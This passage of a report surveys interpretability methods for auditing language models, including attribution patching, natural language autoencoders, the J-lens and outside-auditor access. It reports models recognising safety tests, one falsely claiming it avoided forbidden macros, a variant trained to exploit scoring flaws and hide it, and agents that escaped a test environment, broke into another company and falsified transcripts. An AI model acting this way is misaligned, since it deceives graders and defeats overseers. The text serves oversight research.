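AtP\* corrects both problems. It calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps, which takes less computation than two forward passes. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −9, the estimate still includes the head's direct effect of 10.

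On Chinchilla, the 80 extra backward passes would bring the total to the equivalent of roughly 166 forward passes, still about 3,000 times fewer than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt. The researcher then patches the highest-ranked components exactly, which removes false positives. This step can't recover components that the ranking missed, so AtP\* includes a test that patches random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

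Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They measured accuracy by how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, counting the passes used for exact checks. AtP\* did best, followed by plain attribution patching, which easily beat the other methods they tried. They tested only whether the ranking was useful, not whether the estimated effect sizes were right.

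### Newer corrections on open models

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from a set of rules that treat attention weights and some other nonlinear steps as fixed. It takes about as much computation as plain attribution patching. The test used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the model should answer "Mary". For the feed-forward steps of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters.

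Plain attribution patching can be very inaccurate even for the most important components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared it with exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. They traced most of the error to how later layers respond to the patched activation, and corrected for it by adding a term for how the gradient changes.

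On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step version of this correction cut the error from 20% to 3.5% on the John and Mary task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall, the kind of task in the Eiffel Tower example. Even the single-step version needs a forward pass and two backward passes for each head it corrects, so correcting one head takes more computation than patching it exactly.

A more practical approach is to patch a few components exactly and use the results to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that on a given prompt, the estimates for many neurons are off in the same direction. They patch a small representative sample, take the median error and adjust the estimates for all unpatched neurons by that amount. They use the remaining runs to patch the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

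On Qwen3-32B, this method patched 1% of the neurons in each tested layer and took 3.5 to 6.5 seconds per layer. Its error was 14% to 18% lower than when the researchers spent the same time only checking the largest estimates. At that speed, a model with 60 layers would take 3.5 to 6.5 minutes per prompt. Qwen3-32B uses about as many parameters per token as Kimi K2, so the computation looks manageable for a frontier model. However, the tests covered only short, controlled language tasks.

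*Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why models make mistakes with brackets, first tried an approximation of activation patching that scores the connections between components. The connections it selected didn't account for enough of the model's performance, so the researchers went back to exact patching and tested only attention heads to limit the compute.

### Why patching can't monitor traffic

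Attribution patching uses too much computation to run on every exchange. Serving the model already provides one of the two forward passes it needs, but the second forward pass and the backward pass would increase the computation needed to process the text by as much as 300%, about three times what a second model of the same size would add.

The main problem is that a live request has no contrasting prompt, and faster computation wouldn't change that. To use patching on a suspicious chemistry question, somebody would have to write a harmless version that differed only in the dangerous detail, which means already knowing the detail the monitor is supposed to find.

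The researcher also has to choose an output to measure. It's easy to measure whether the model favors "Paris" over "Rome", but an agent's decision may not be expressed in any single token, which is also a problem for attribution graphs. Ordinary serving doesn't provide the write access to activations that exact patching needs, or the gradients that attribution patching needs. The result is a location, such as a head in layer 24, and knowing that this head influenced the answer doesn't give a system grounds to block a request.

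### Confirming what a cheaper tool found

Before a release, a developer can choose the question and prepare the prompts. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-4o, using an SAE to narrow the search and causal tests to follow it up. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned the model on bad advice and used an SAE with 2 million features to look for those whose activity had changed most. Some features that became more active were causally linked to misaligned behaviour, and some that became less active to aligned behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use attribution on SAE features to investigate misaligned answers.

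The computation for a focused test can cost less than a dollar. Suppose a probe on Kimi K2 suggests that the model registers when someone is testing it, and the developer wants to know whether this affects its behaviour. A researcher could write 100 pairs of 1,000-token tasks that differ only in whether they contain signs of a test, then swap the activation at one position, one layer at a time, across all 61 layers. The 6,100 patched runs would take about 13 minutes of H100 time and cost 65 cents. Writing the pairs and interpreting the results would cost $2,000 if it took one person a 40-hour week at $50 an hour.

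If a swap changes the model's behaviour, the developer has much stronger evidence that the signal matters than the probe's score gives, and knows which layer to monitor. The signal could still matter even if no swap changes the behaviour, because the model may carry the same information at other positions.

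## The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6: turning activations into text

Activation patching can confirm a suspicion about a model, but auditors need a suspicion to test. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) help them form one by turning activations into text. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they helped trace one fault to training data and showed signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. Each explanation takes about 500 generated tokens, so reading one activation takes roughly 500 times as much computation as the model used on the token it came from. Doing this for all live traffic would be unaffordable, but an audit that reads 50 activations per transcript would cost about a dollar per transcript.

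### How training produces readable explanations

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call the two copies of the model in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a prompt in which one activation from a single layer replaces a word, and it writes four or five snippets of text about that activation. The reconstructor then estimates the activation from those snippets.

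At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text that broke off partway and summarise what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

Both copies then train together on new activations, without any summaries. If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstructor's estimate, the error is

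error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations that lead to smaller errors. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its original style.

The paper measures progress by the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

share explained = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

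Guessing the average activation every time would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The pair scored 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training, so the text still leaves out a fair amount of each activation.

This score doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To test for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But some early runs that skipped the summaries ended in garbled text, even as their scores rose.

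### Russian replies and a rigged calculator

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the explanations kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, though nothing in the message suggested it. The researchers read five such transcripts, each with a different language, and found the same pattern. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

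A probe probably wouldn't have found this, since nobody would have thought to train one for "the user is secretly Russian". An engineer could have guessed from the behaviour alone that bad training data was the cause, but the explanations narrowed the search.

In another case, the researchers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that result. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported the idea that the model had worked out the answer early, since features for "ends with 91" were already active while it read the question.

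In the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it hadn't. The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead whatever was grading the task, but the model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

### Signs that the model recognised a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a safety test, which makes the test less informative. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and in the example transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, one explanation of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

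To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and used the verbalizer to explain the activation at each one. They then used a language model to classify whether each explanation referred to being tested, and counted a transcript if at least one explanation did. Two authors graded 186 explanations by hand, and their grades matched the language model's on 97% of them.

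Anthropic reports signs of test awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned it in writing. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share for training. The grader also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the written text contained no sign of awareness.

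The SWE-bench result is probably the less worrying of the two. The benchmark is public and has a recognisable format, and some explanations named it. A model may solve a coding exercise in the usual way even if it recognises it, but it has an obvious reason to behave well when it recognises a test of destructive behaviour.

The percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers read, and they don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. If 1% of a transcript's tokens carry signs of awareness, 50 random readings have a 39% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 5%. This may be why the blackmail test produced fewer positives from explanations than from the model's own written reasoning. But even explanations of tokens right next to a written remark about testing didn't mention awareness, so more readings might not have solved the problem.

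Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether its measured awareness of being tested moved in the expected direction. They rewrote the exam questions in eleven evaluations as requests a user might send, such as a chemist asking for help with a lab sample. Signs of awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. When the researchers steered the model by adding a direction for "this is a test" to its activations, measured awareness rose, and it fell when they subtracted the direction.

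Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take far fewer tokens, perhaps 20 compared with 25,000 for 50 explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer explanations because a direct question might lead the model to notice clues it had missed earlier, and because a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that linear probes might also work. For this one property, a probe would be the obvious choice for routine use, with NLAs used occasionally to check whether it still works.

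### When an explanation is wrong

NLA explanations often contain false statements. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included a royal chronicle that wasn't in the passage. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the text from the explanations and check them against it. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so longer training may not fix the problem.

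True claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, and removing them damages the reconstruction more. Both patterns hold on average but are too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that repeat across explanations and seek other evidence before relying on them.

These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can look up. They can't verify a claim that the model is planning to mislead a grader. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible motive that the activation never contained. A probe or an SAE is much less able to add content in this way.

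Steering experiments provide some evidence that the explanations describe something the model uses. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, an explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the explanation to mouse words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The new rhyme was usually "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

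The researchers also tested an edit that didn't contain the new answer. A system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme example, but the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

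### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the Claude variant that added verses to its poems. This variant is a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in its scoring models. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 of these flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide why it was doing so.

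An automated auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model and used different sets of tools. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% with other tools, including SAEs. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, received one that included chocolate, and found explanations linking the chocolate to known biases in scoring models.

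A developer could run the auditor many times. If attempts are independent, 19 to 24 would give a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with about 100 at a success rate of 3%. Most of the reports would still be wrong, and somebody would have to work out which were right.

The comparison may slightly favour NLAs, because the researchers changed the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals after finding that the old rules undervalued it. They made this change before running the grader on all the reports. When auditors could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, they found the study almost immediately and NLAs didn't help. A developer that still has its training data should therefore search it first, but the search works best when somebody already knows what to look for.

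The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for these flaws. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through picked up individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. In a real audit, nobody would know the right layer beforehand, and covering several would mean training several NLAs.

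### Reading one token in 50,000

The verbalizer has the same architecture as the model it explains, so each token it writes takes about as much computation as each token the model processes. At 500 tokens per explanation:

overhead = 500 × share of activations read

To keep the overhead at 1%, a developer could read only one activation in 50,000. For a price, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* is a useful reference. In it, Anthropic lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an explanation from a model at that price would cost 2 cents. Applied to a 200,000-token agent session, this gives:

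| Activations read | Overhead | Explanations per session | Price per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000% | 200,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 100% | 400 | $8 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10% | 40 | $0.80 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1% | 4 | $0.08 |

These are customer prices, and Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower. But input tokens are much cheaper than output tokens. At these prices, an explanation costs as much as 2,500 input tokens, so a service that mostly processes long prompts would have to sample only one activation in 250,000 to keep the added cost at 1%.

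Four random readings per session would find a persistent theme but would almost certainly miss a brief plan. If the relevant reasoning took up 100 of the 200,000 tokens, the chance of sampling any of it would be 0.2%. Reading every token isn't realistic even in an audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at around 10,000 tokens for a single transcript, which would cost $200 at the same price, so an investigator has to choose which parts of a longer transcript to read.

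Generating one explanation on Kimi K2 would take about 32 trillion operations, more than 2 billion times as many as a linear probe on one layer uses per token. Running the reconstructor to check each explanation would add perhaps two-thirds more operations.

Building an NLA costs less than these running costs might suggest. The paper reports training compute only for Google's open Gemma 3 27B. Reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, which is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at $3 an hour. That excludes the first stage, which uses the summaries. Kimi K2 needs about a fifth more computation per token than Gemma 3 27B, but it has 37 times as many weights to hold in memory, and a developer would have to train two copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training an NLA may be prohibitively expensive for frontier models, although Anthropic has done it for several of its own.

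Anthropic usually trains its NLAs on early versions of a Claude model and has found that they transfer well between fine-tuned versions, though it hasn't studied this carefully. If that holds, a developer could have an NLA ready before the final model is finished.

### The J-lens: single words at a fraction of the cost

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a readout that uses far less computation, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a way to find words that a model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says them. For each layer, the researchers measure how small changes in an activation affect the activations at the end of the model, both at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts into one table of numbers, J. The readout for an activation h is then

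word scores = W × normalise(J × h)

where W is the table the model already uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token. The result is a ranked list of words.

The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from an activation's role on one prompt. In Anthropic's safety tests, the lists included words that the model didn't output, such as "leverage", "panic" and "fictional". For the Haiku variant trained to exploit its scoring models, they included "reward" and "bias". The J-lens can't produce sentences or show how two words are related, and its lists are mostly unreadable in about the first third of a model's layers.

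A full list for one layer of Kimi K2 would take about 2.4 billion operations, assuming a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. That is nearly 4% of the forward pass, or about 13,000 times less than an NLA explanation. A developer could compute the list for one token in four and stay below 1% overhead. Tracking only 100 chosen words would take about as much computation as 100 linear probes, because each word has its own direction in activation space. This would give each word's raw score but not its rank in the full vocabulary.

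Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, fitted a J-lens to Kimi K3 using 14 short passages. Each passage needed 7,168 backward passes, one for every number in the activation, and took 5.25 hours on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. The total was about 592 GPU-hours, or $3,000 at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, fitting on Anthropic's 1,000 prompts would take 42,000 GPU-hours and cost $210,000.

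Better engineering could probably cut the 42 GPU-hours Fireworks needed by a great deal. By the operation count, the backward passes for a 40-token passage should take about two minutes on one H100. Most of the time must have gone on something other than arithmetic, such as moving the weights of a very large model for a very small batch.

In the company's clearest experiment, K3 produced identical copies of a sentence about a painting, one while concentrating on 3² − 2 and the other while concentrating on citrus fruits. Arithmetic words or numbers appeared in the top ten at nine of the ten token positions in the first case, and citrus words at eight of ten in the second, with no overlap between the two. Fireworks also reports that all 20 of its word lists had at least one match in K3's readouts, but it had chosen the lists using those readouts. The result for a smaller Qwen model is more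 informative, because 19 of the same 20 lists matched there. The lens missed intermediate results such as 21 and 42 in Qwen, which splits them into separate digits.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, measures each group's effects separately and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. It still produces one table per layer, so it takes no more compute to run. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps a model used in its reasoning.

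### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Anthropic published work on them in December 2025. An oracle's answer can be a single word rather than 500 tokens. With a 20-token question, each reading would take roughly 20 times as much compute as processing one token, so a developer could read about one activation in 2,000 with 1% overhead.

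But an oracle's user has to know what to ask, and the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points. When asked about a request to get past an electronic lock, one oracle invented a confident explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers had trained these oracles on one narrow set of questions, so better oracles are likely. They also found that simpler and cheaper training often worked as well as starting from an NLA.

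### What developers report at release

Anthropic was already checking models' internals before it had NLAs. Its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used SAE features and steering to find out whether the model behaved worse when it was less able to recognise a test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concludes from this work that simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

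For the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic built its steering directions by comparing activations on a prompt that mentioned testing with those on a matched prompt that didn't. It then subtracted the difference at every layer, in increasing amounts, while the model went through nine alignment tests. On six of them, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested to begin with. On the other three, both written and unwritten signs of awareness declined steadily. Steering adds little arithmetic, about 440,000 additions per token on a model like Kimi K2, but each strength requires running the tests again, so five strengths take about five times as much compute as a single round.

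The need for such checks has grown. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A month later, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on white-box findings, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. According to Lindsey, the card also reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

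OpenAI has reported a similar trend, with GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. That finding is about how well text monitors work and doesn't involve reading activations. The probes that OpenAI and Google have described run on live traffic and aren't part of a release audit. Outsiders know more about how Anthropic examines a model's internals before release, mainly because Anthropic has published case studies.

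Internal tools can also be missing when something goes wrong. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither OpenAI's report nor the one by METR, an independent evaluation group, mentions activations or interpretability. METR's investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and had no way to query the main model involved. The agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

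Reading 1,300 transcripts at 50 explanations each would cost about $1,300 at Fable 5.2's price. But OpenAI would have needed an NLA for that model, and activations recomputed from a falsified transcript would reflect the falsified text. OpenAI also said its current monitor of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, so a text monitor would apparently have been enough in this case.

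Anthropic's use of tools that translate activations into text now extends beyond release audits. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that these tools are becoming the basis for monitors the company runs in production, but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. That caution seems right, given how often NLA explanations contain false details. The computation NLAs require also limits how such a monitor could work. If a probe flagged 1% of exchanges of about 10,500 tokens, and an NLA read ten activations in each flagged exchange, the explanations would add about 0.5% to the total computation.

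## What outside auditors can run without holding the weights

Only the developer of a closed model can supply the activations, gradients or weights that interpretability tools need. An auditor could run a linear probe as easily as the developer can, so the auditor's main obstacle is getting permission. In 2026 OpenAI let outsiders see more of its work than before, but most of what it offered was text, records and conversations with staff. Of the four groups it invited in November, only the interpretability company Goodfire announced that it would analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

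### From text to weights

Access comes in levels, and each level allows more tools:

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can run |
|---|---|
| Text, sometimes including the model's raw reasoning | LLM monitors, attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| Probabilities or logits for the next token | Measurements of how strongly the model favours one answer |
| Activations | Probes, existing SAEs, training of new SAEs |
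| Gradients and the ability to change activations | Steering, activation patching, attribution graphs, fitting a J-lens |
| Weights | Everything above, plus fine-tuning the model and training an NLA from copies of it |

An auditor without the weights can't train an NLA, because training starts from two copies of the model. The developer could run its own NLA on activations the auditor chooses, but the auditor would then depend on the developer for the tool as well as the model.

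An auditor working on the developer's premises can have any of these levels of access, depending on the contract. They might see only transcripts, while a remote researcher with an open model can change any activation. Being on site mainly helps with things no interface provides, such as access to training records and to the engineers who can explain them.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much the level of access can matter. Henry recounts that the model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to provoke it, but in over 80% of them its output mentioned that it might be in a test. When Anthropic steered the model away from recognising tests, misaligned actions rose to 8% or 9% with some steering directions, though most settings stayed between 0 and 5%. Steering in random directions had no such effect. An auditor with access only to text would have reported no misaligned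 actions. Anthropic didn't conclude that the model was scheming, and even at its worst the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, but the auditor couldn't have found that out either.

An auditor who can't read the deployed model's internals could run a smaller open model on the same text and read its internals instead. Rakuten's personal data filter works this way. This is a reasonable way to detect what a text contains. It is less suitable for finding out whether the deployed model recognised a test, because the smaller model may not have recognised it.

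### What activations can give away

Developers worry that an interface for auditors could leak the model itself. Part of this worry is well founded, and the mathematics is simple. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation h by a table of weights W to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W h

In a model like Kimi K2, W has about 160,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 7,168 columns, which is the model's width. If an auditor collects the full list of logits for many prompts, each list is a combination of those same 7,168 columns. After about 7,168 varied prompts, every new list can be built from the old ones. The auditor has then learned the model's width, and has W up to an unknown mixing of its columns. An auditor who also receives h can solve for W exactly, apart from small complications such as rounding.

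In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this kind of attack through OpenAI's public interface to recover the final table of two older models for under $20, without seeing any activations. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

For Kimi K2, that table would contain about 1.1 billion numbers, roughly a thousandth of the weights. The other layers are much harder to recover because their steps are nonlinear and mix information between tokens. Activations from every layer would still help a competitor train an imitation, since they show the model's intermediate computations as well as its answer. An auditor who gets activations from one middle layer, without logits, learns far less.

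The size of the activations causes a separate problem. For a 200,000-token session on Kimi K2, one layer's activations take up 2.9 gigabytes, and all 61 layers' take up 175 gigabytes. Some developers defend against theft by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. Such a limit is hard to enforce if auditors need activations from every layer. Kimi K2's weights would take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and an auditor would download about that much data in six such sessions.

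Activations can also expose what users wrote. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. A chatbot's activations differ from those embeddings, but NLAs show that they also hold a lot of readable information. Developers should therefore protect the activations from a private conversation as carefully as the conversation itself. Auditors can avoid most of this problem by using their own prompts or conversations that users have agreed to share, but then they can't study how the model behaves in ordinary private use.

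The remaining reason is trade secrecy, which applies to plain text too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and testers need written approval before they publish. The company says it gives deeper access, such as raw reasoning or models without safety training, when an evaluation requires it, under strict security measures. It offers all testers payment or free use of its models and says no payment depends on the results.

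Developers have good security and secrecy reasons to control what they share outside the company, but those reasons are weaker for refusing an auditor a probe score, which reveals very little about the weights.

### The METR investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much outsiders can learn from text. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model, an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and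 that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. OpenAI raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

A worrying weakness of this arrangement was that about 5% of the agents involved in the attack had themselves run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and in one case failed to spell out that an agent's behaviour was malicious. METR didn't catch its analysis agents lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

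Reading activations would have added comparatively little to the bill. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens each, they totaled 3.9 billion. At the speed Goodfire reached on Kimi K2 Thinking, collecting one layer's activations for every token would take about 620 GPU-hours, or $1,900 at $3 an hour. The prototype may be much larger than Kimi K2 Thinking, and long contexts slow processing, but even at ten times that price the activations would cost less than 5% of the credits. A set of probes could then have scored every token, and the investigators could have used the scores to find passages worth reading.

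But OpenAI would have had to bring the prototype back into use, and someone would have had to train probes for it. The probes might also have found little that the raw reasoning didn't already show, because the agents discussed their cheating quite openly, which made the text unusually informative. The strongest argument for probes here is that the investigators could have used them to check GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries without relying on GPT-5.6 Sol.

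The investigation also shows how much outsiders depend on what a developer chooses to hand over. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier ones. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

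OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the raw reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement calls during editing.

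### Four groups inside OpenAI

According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, wants outsiders to have the same access as employees. It has also proposed assessments of whole training runs, which could draw on intermediate versions of the model, the training tasks, the reward signals and the developer's responses to warning signs.

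In September 2026, companies promised something close to this. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

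OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The terms differ a good deal from one group to another:

| Group | Access announced | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
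| Apollo Research | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI provides tools and computing |
| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR's policy is not to take payment for such assessments |
| Goodfire | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software | OpenAI's summary doesn't give financial terms |

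Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed access terms. Transluce staff have six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the intended task). OpenAI approves each staff member. The list of permitted access doesn't include activations, gradients or weights, but Transluce can use some of its own tools on the available models and can request more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

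Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was one of them. But the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read them.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine: whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Probes would suit the last question, although the announced access is mainly to checkpoints and records. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affected its conclusions. Before publishing anything it learned only from talking to employees,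 it must establish the fact independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

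Goodfire comes closest to the kind of audit this report is about, but it is the least clearly independent. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer while OpenAI was trying to understand its security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition, and Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, is one of its investors. None of this makes Goodfire's measurements wrong, but a company that sells interpretability tools to a developer isn't in a good position to certify that developer's models.

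*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers start hosting such assessments now, make them continuous and have evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. It argues that on-site work allows deeper access under stronger security controls. That should apply especially to activations, because an auditor working on the developer's machines doesn't have to take the data away.

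A pilot of six weeks or four months is short for interpretability work. Goodfire collected the activations for an SAE in six hours, but only after its engineers had adapted the serving software. An auditor starting from nothing could spend much of the visit adapting the software. The developer could save this time by keeping a working interface for activations between visits, and its own safety researchers would probably want one too.

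### A game of deliberate underperformance

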